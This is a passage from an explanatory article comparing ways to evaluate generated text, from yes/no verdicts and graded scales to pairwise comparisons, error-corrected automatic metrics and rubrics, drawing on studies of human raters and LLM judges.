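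A test of the new method used stories by people and by different sizes of the language model GPT-3. The method produced all five of the expected results, such as a preference for each model over the next smaller one, while a five-point scale produced two. The expectations came from earlier work, though, and nobody had independently established that these raters preferred the larger models' stories.

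Users are often generous with scores. In *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), people gave the top score to 44% of their own conversations with a chatbot. An expert who reviewed 50 of those conversations scored 27 of them lower.

### Tied scores from automatic judges

Automatic judges' scores also cluster near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) gave 12 judges 5,000 pairs of replies in which GPT-4 had preferred one reply. The judges scored each reply separately from 1 to 5. Depending on the judge, the preferred reply scored higher in 17% to 50% of the pairs, and the two replies tied in 43% to 69%. If ties count as agreement with GPT-4, the judges agreed with it in 75% to 94% of the pairs. On a scale from 1 to 10, 23% to 48% of the pairs were still tied.

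The scores also varied from run to run. When each judge scored the same reply ten times, even the most consistent judge gave its most common score less than 80% of the time.

A scale with more points adds less detail than its length suggests. Gondara and colleagues' judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 scores on a scale from 0 to 100, and mostly chose multiples of five. By a measure like the effective number of ideas, the long scale was equivalent to 7 to 12 equally common scores, compared with 3 or 4 for the scale from 1 to 5. More points don't necessarily make a judge agree more with people either. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the strongest agreement between people and models on a scale from 0 to 5, and the weakest on one from 0 to 10.

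Girrbach and colleagues get finer scores from the probabilities that a model computes before it gives its answer:

score = Σ n · P(the judge answers n)

If a judge is 60% likely to answer 4 and 40% likely to answer 5, the average weighted by those probabilities is 4.4. Using this average as the score breaks most ties and gives the same result every time. The same method works with a yes/no question, where the score is the probability of "yes". In Girrbach and colleagues' tests, both versions picked the preferred reply at least as often as ordinary scores from 1 to 10. The probability of "yes" matched graded human ratings less well, because it was usually close to 0 or 1.

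### Comparisons

A rater who compares (b) with (f) doesn't need to know what a 4 means. Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues (2023), in *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation*, define a *preference oracle* for such judgements:

Ω: I × O × O → {>, =, <}

A comparison oracle takes an input and two outputs, and returns > if the first output is better, < if the second is better, and = if neither is.

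The preference oracle can rank (f) above (b), but it doesn't show whether either is good enough. If the only candidates are (d), which falsely reports that the pool will stay open, and a recipe for onion soup, a rater who has to choose will pick one even though an editor should print neither. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* let its raters answer "Both Good" or "Both Bad", which partly restores the yes/no verdict. But when a rater picks A, that choice still doesn't show whether A was adequate.

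Counting wins also doesn't measure how badly a system loses. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that people may reject a system that wins most of its comparisons if it occasionally fails catastrophically.

A further difficulty is that preferences can go round in a circle. Suppose three raters rank (a), (b) and the word-for-word copy (e):

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 wants a reason, briefly | (a) | (b) | (e) |
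| Rater 2 wants no unsupported claims | (b) | (e) | (a) |
| Rater 3 wants detail | (e) | (a) | (b) |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer (a) to (b), raters 1 and 2 prefer (b) to (e), and raters 2 and 3 prefer (e) to (a). Each rater is consistent, but their majority preferences form a *Condorcet cycle*, in which for every candidate there is another that most raters prefer.

If three raters ranked three summaries at random, a cycle would occur in one case in 18. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, in a model of random preferences, a cycle among some of the responses becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Real raters agree more often than random ones, so cycles should be rarer, and a cycle among mediocre summaries doesn't matter if everyone prefers (f). A single automatic judge can also produce a cycle, as *Investigating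 Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) observed.

Evaluators often turn comparisons into a ranking with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each system a strength s and assumes that

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

The strengths always form a ranking, so the model will rank the systems even if the raters' preferences form a cycle.

The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of answers. Six answers make 15 pairs, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes, and judging each pair in both orders takes 30 comparisons. For 100 answers, there are 4,950 pairs and 9,900 comparisons. *DataMan* (2025), which selects training texts for language models, rates each text separately, partly for this reason and partly to keep every acceptable text, not only those that win comparisons.

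### Correcting errors in automatic comparisons

An automatic metric can do the comparing, but it makes mistakes. For a yes/no metric, two error rates are enough. Deriu and colleagues need a three-by-three table, the *mixture matrix* μ, which gives the probability of each answer from the metric for each true result. For example:

| The metric's answer | A is better | Neither is better | B is better |
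|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Neither is better | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B is better | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The zeros are realistic, because most metrics return decimals and almost never give two texts exactly the same score. If p lists the true shares of wins, draws and losses for A, the metric will on average report

p̂ = μp

Suppose system A is better on 40% of inputs, B is better on 30%, and the rest are draws. If the metric scores A higher on 70% of the inputs where A is better, 20% of those where B is better and 30% of the draws, it favours A on 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 43% of all inputs and B on 57%. It ranks the worse system first, largely because it tends to favour B in draws.

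Knowing μ isn't enough to undo this, because the same 43% would result if A were better on 32.5% of inputs and B on all the others. Deriu and colleagues therefore combine the metric's outputs with human comparisons. Their method is similar to the one von Däniken and colleagues used for yes/no verdicts, but it uses a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. They count A as significantly better if the probability that it wins more often than it loses is above 0.975.

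One procedure for ranking several systems collects human comparisons in batches. After each batch, it tests every pair of systems and stops collecting comparisons for the pairs it has decided, so the remaining effort goes to closely matched pairs.

The tests covered chatbots, summarisers and translation systems. Without correction, the metrics led to the same conclusions as the human ratings for only 47% to 55% of system pairs, and reversed the order for 7% to 19%. The correction eliminated the reversals. The procedure needed about half of the available human comparisons for chatbots, 40% for summaries and a third for translation.

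Most of that saving came from stopping early. Without any metric, the procedure needed 59%, 43% and 34% of the human comparisons. In translation, it also found a significant difference for 35% of system pairs where the full human evaluation had found none. Deriu and colleagues suggest that the extra automatic ratings may have revealed real differences, but the figure was the same when they used human ratings alone, so false alarms from repeated testing are a more likely cause.

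The method also ignores draws when it picks a winner. Deriu and colleagues concede that, with a large enough sample, a system winning 2% of comparisons, losing 1% and drawing the rest will count as significantly better, though users would hardly notice a difference.

### Rubrics

A rubric replaces the single verdict with many small ones. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well chatbots answer medical questions, is a large current example. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it has 48,562 different criteria. A language model decides whether a reply meets each criterion that applies, and the reply's score is

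points for the criteria it meets / largest possible number of points

A rubric for the council news might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | (b) | (c) | (d) | (e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the closure | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Contains nothing false | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Mentions the free entry | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Has at most 20 words | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 11 |

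An editor can easily see why (c) and (d) scored badly. But the copy, (e), comes first because brevity is worth only one point, which is too little to offset its completeness. If brevity were worth three points, (b) would win by 12 to 11.

Dividing the criteria more finely can also change the result. Splitting "contains nothing false" into four criteria of four points each would make accuracy count four times as much. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests AI-built financial spreadsheets against 129 criteria, avoids this by fixing each category's weight in advance and dividing it among that category's criteria.

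The alternative to adding up points is to require every criterion. None of the four candidates above would then pass, since even (b) omits the free entry. This rule makes long rubrics hard to pass. A system that meets each of ten independent criteria 95% of the time meets all ten 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time, while its average score is 95%. *FinFIRST* (2026), which tests financial research with 701 criteria for 123 questions, reports both a weighted score and a "strict pass" for answers that meet every criterion.

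Requiring a text to meet every criterion makes sense if all of them are essential, but rubrics often include extras. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a test of research reports with an average of 14 criteria per question. Of these criteria, 14% are core findings and 35% are nice-to-have details. An evaluator could require the core findings and add up points for the rest.

A rubric can also omit something important. "Free Park Road entry, closing Elm Street pool" gets all 12 points on the rubric above because no criterion requires a readable sentence. *PRBench* (2025), a test of legal and financial advice, requires its criteria to cover every aspect of a perfect response and each to test only one thing. An independent expert checked the finished rubrics, and agreement on their criteria was 93.9%. This is good evidence that the listed criteria are sound but weaker evidence that the list is complete,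 since missing criteria are as hard to notice as missing answers in a key.

### Agreement on small verdicts

Smaller questions don't always produce better agreement. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 34 of HealthBench's criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two of them would agree in about 65% of cases by chance, which makes kappa just under 0.4.

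HealthBench's automatic grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' verdicts. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", giving the two labels equal weight (*ClinConsensus*, 2026). A grader that marked everything as met would match 77% of the physicians' verdicts but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44. Borgohain and Mariathas report that agreement between physicians, and between physicians and the model, ranged from 55% to 75%, so GPT-4.1 matched the physicians about as well as they matched each other.

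The physicians were about equally strict. Differences in leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, so the yes/no questions seem to have largely avoided the problem with the painting experts' scores. Differences between the criteria explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. The odds of physicians disagreeing more than doubled when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, but real uncertainty in medical knowledge made no difference.

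Agreement between people applying a rubric varies with the subject. Two people who checked software specifications for *SLR-Eval* (2026) agreed on 89.6% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.75. Experts who judged operational plans for *MA-Bench* (2026) had an average kappa of 0.43.

### The same outputs in several formats

Some recent experiments apply different formats to the same outputs. Gondara and colleagues tested five. The table shows the results for one of their judges, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with GPT-4's earlier scores as the standard:

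| Format | Requests with a tie for first place | Chosen reply is also GPT-4's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 78% | 50.5% |
| 1 to 5 | 60% | 58.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 45% | 60.7% |
| Comparison with one fixed reply | 23% | 52.6% |
| Comparison of every pair | 5% | 54.4% |

Random choice would have matched GPT-4 on 35.7% of requests. Yes/no verdicts did worst, mainly because of the ties. The poor results for comparisons are less informative, since the judge was given each pair in only one order. It tended to choose the second reply, and when there were four candidates it chose the last one 45% of the time. Another judge, Nemotron, tended to choose the first reply. When given two copies of the same reply, it called a tie only 42% of the time.

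Gondara and colleagues then trained small models on the replies selected with each format. These models generally beat models trained on random replies, but no format was reliably better than another. The yes/no format did worse than the 1-to-5 scale in all 12 comparisons, but by margins too small to be conclusive.

In a better-controlled test, *PersEvalBench* (2026) had five judges assess whether replies made appropriate use of what a chatbot knew about the user. Each of the 403 pairs contained one appropriate reply and one faulty one. When the judges scored each reply separately from 1 to 5, the appropriate reply scored higher in 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%. When they compared the two replies directly, seeing each pair in both orders, they picked the appropriate one 89.0% of the time. Breaking the ties at random would raise the 63.0% to 81%, which would cut the advantage of direct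 comparison from 26 percentage points to 8.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how well each format separates systems. With a single judge, reliability can't rise above

σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²)

however many prompts the evaluator adds. Here σ_s² is the variance between systems, and σ_sj² is the variance that arises because judges favour different systems. A reliability of 1 is perfect, and 0.8 is the usual target. With scores from 0 to 5 and six current judges, the limit was between 0.80 and 0.93 on four sets of prompts. With comparisons, it was 0.986.

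The comparison result comes from only 11 systems and four judges, and the lower end of its 95% interval is 0.93, close to the best result for scores. High reliability also doesn't make small differences detectable. With one judge and 30 prompts, two systems' win rates had to differ by 19 points, and even with 805 prompts they had to differ by almost 10.

The order of the outputs matters here too. A system's win rate was 8.6 points higher when its output came first, more than the median improvement of 7.0 points in the published comparisons Anand collected. Only about 16% of the papers Anand examined controlled for order. Other details of the procedure can matter as much as the format. When Anand scored prompts from one test using that test's own instructions, scale and reference answers instead of generic ones, the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 fell from 18 to 3.

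Evidence from human raters is scarcer. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators evaluate the same translations in three ways:

| Task | Krippendorff's alpha, Chinese–English | Krippendorff's alpha, English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Mark errors in one translation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Mark errors in two, side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
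| Pick the better of two | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Picking the better of two translations cost about a third less than marking errors in one translation at a time. It also distinguished more pairs of systems, with p-values below 0.05 for eight of the ten pairs, compared with six for either kind of error marking. But agreement improved only slightly, and the translators had done the first task a year before the other two. Picking the better translation also doesn't show developers what to fix.

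Seeing two texts together can help raters even when they give each text its own score. In *MENLO* (2025), automatic judges graded replies more accurately when they saw two replies to the same prompt together. *Beyond Prompts* found that judges were better at ranking translations for accuracy and fluency when they saw two at once, but they also missed more errors.

Models can disagree with human raters even when they compare texts instead of judging each one separately. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), models compared replies to hateful posts, and their agreement with human raters never exceeded a kappa of 0.25. When they judged which reply to the same post was more suitable, the highest kappa was 0.035.

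### Why keep the yes/no verdict?

Yes/no verdicts remain useful because many evaluations lead to a yes/no decision. Guerdan and colleagues give the examples of filtering out unacceptable outputs and estimating how common they are. An evaluator can do both with graded scores, but has to choose a threshold, and that choice may determine the result. An evaluator can't do either with comparisons unless one of the two texts is a fixed standard, like the freelancers' work in the Remote Labor Index.

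A yes/no verdict is also easy to audit. Anyone who doubts the rejection of (c) can read that output and answer the same question. To dispute an average score of 3.7, they would need to know what each rater meant by a 3 or a 4. The number of verdicts grows only in proportion to the number of outputs. The case for yes/no verdicts is weaker when raters find both answers reasonable, and response sets would then record more than a single verdict.

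Nor does an evaluator have to choose only one format. To pick one of the six summaries, (a) to (f), an editor could first reject the inadequate ones and then compare the rest. If only (b) and (f) survive, this takes six verdicts and one comparison, instead of 15 comparisons, and it can't select a bad summary merely because the others are worse. The right format depends on what the evaluator wants to do:

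| Purpose | Format | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to publish a text | Yes/no verdict | Define "adequate" for the intended use |
| Estimate how many outputs are usable | Yes/no verdicts on a random sample | Report the rule for combining raters |
| Choose the best of several outputs | Yes/no verdicts, then comparisons | Show each pair in both orders |
| Rank a fixed set of systems | Comparisons | Allow ties and check for cycles |
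| Track a weak system's progress | Graded scores | Give every rater the same examples of good and bad outputs |
| Select from thousands of outputs automatically | Graded scores based on the judge's probabilities | Check a sample against human ratings |
| Find out what to repair | Rubric or error marking | Look for faults that no criterion covers |
| Check essential requirements | Rubric that requires every criterion | Leave out optional extras |
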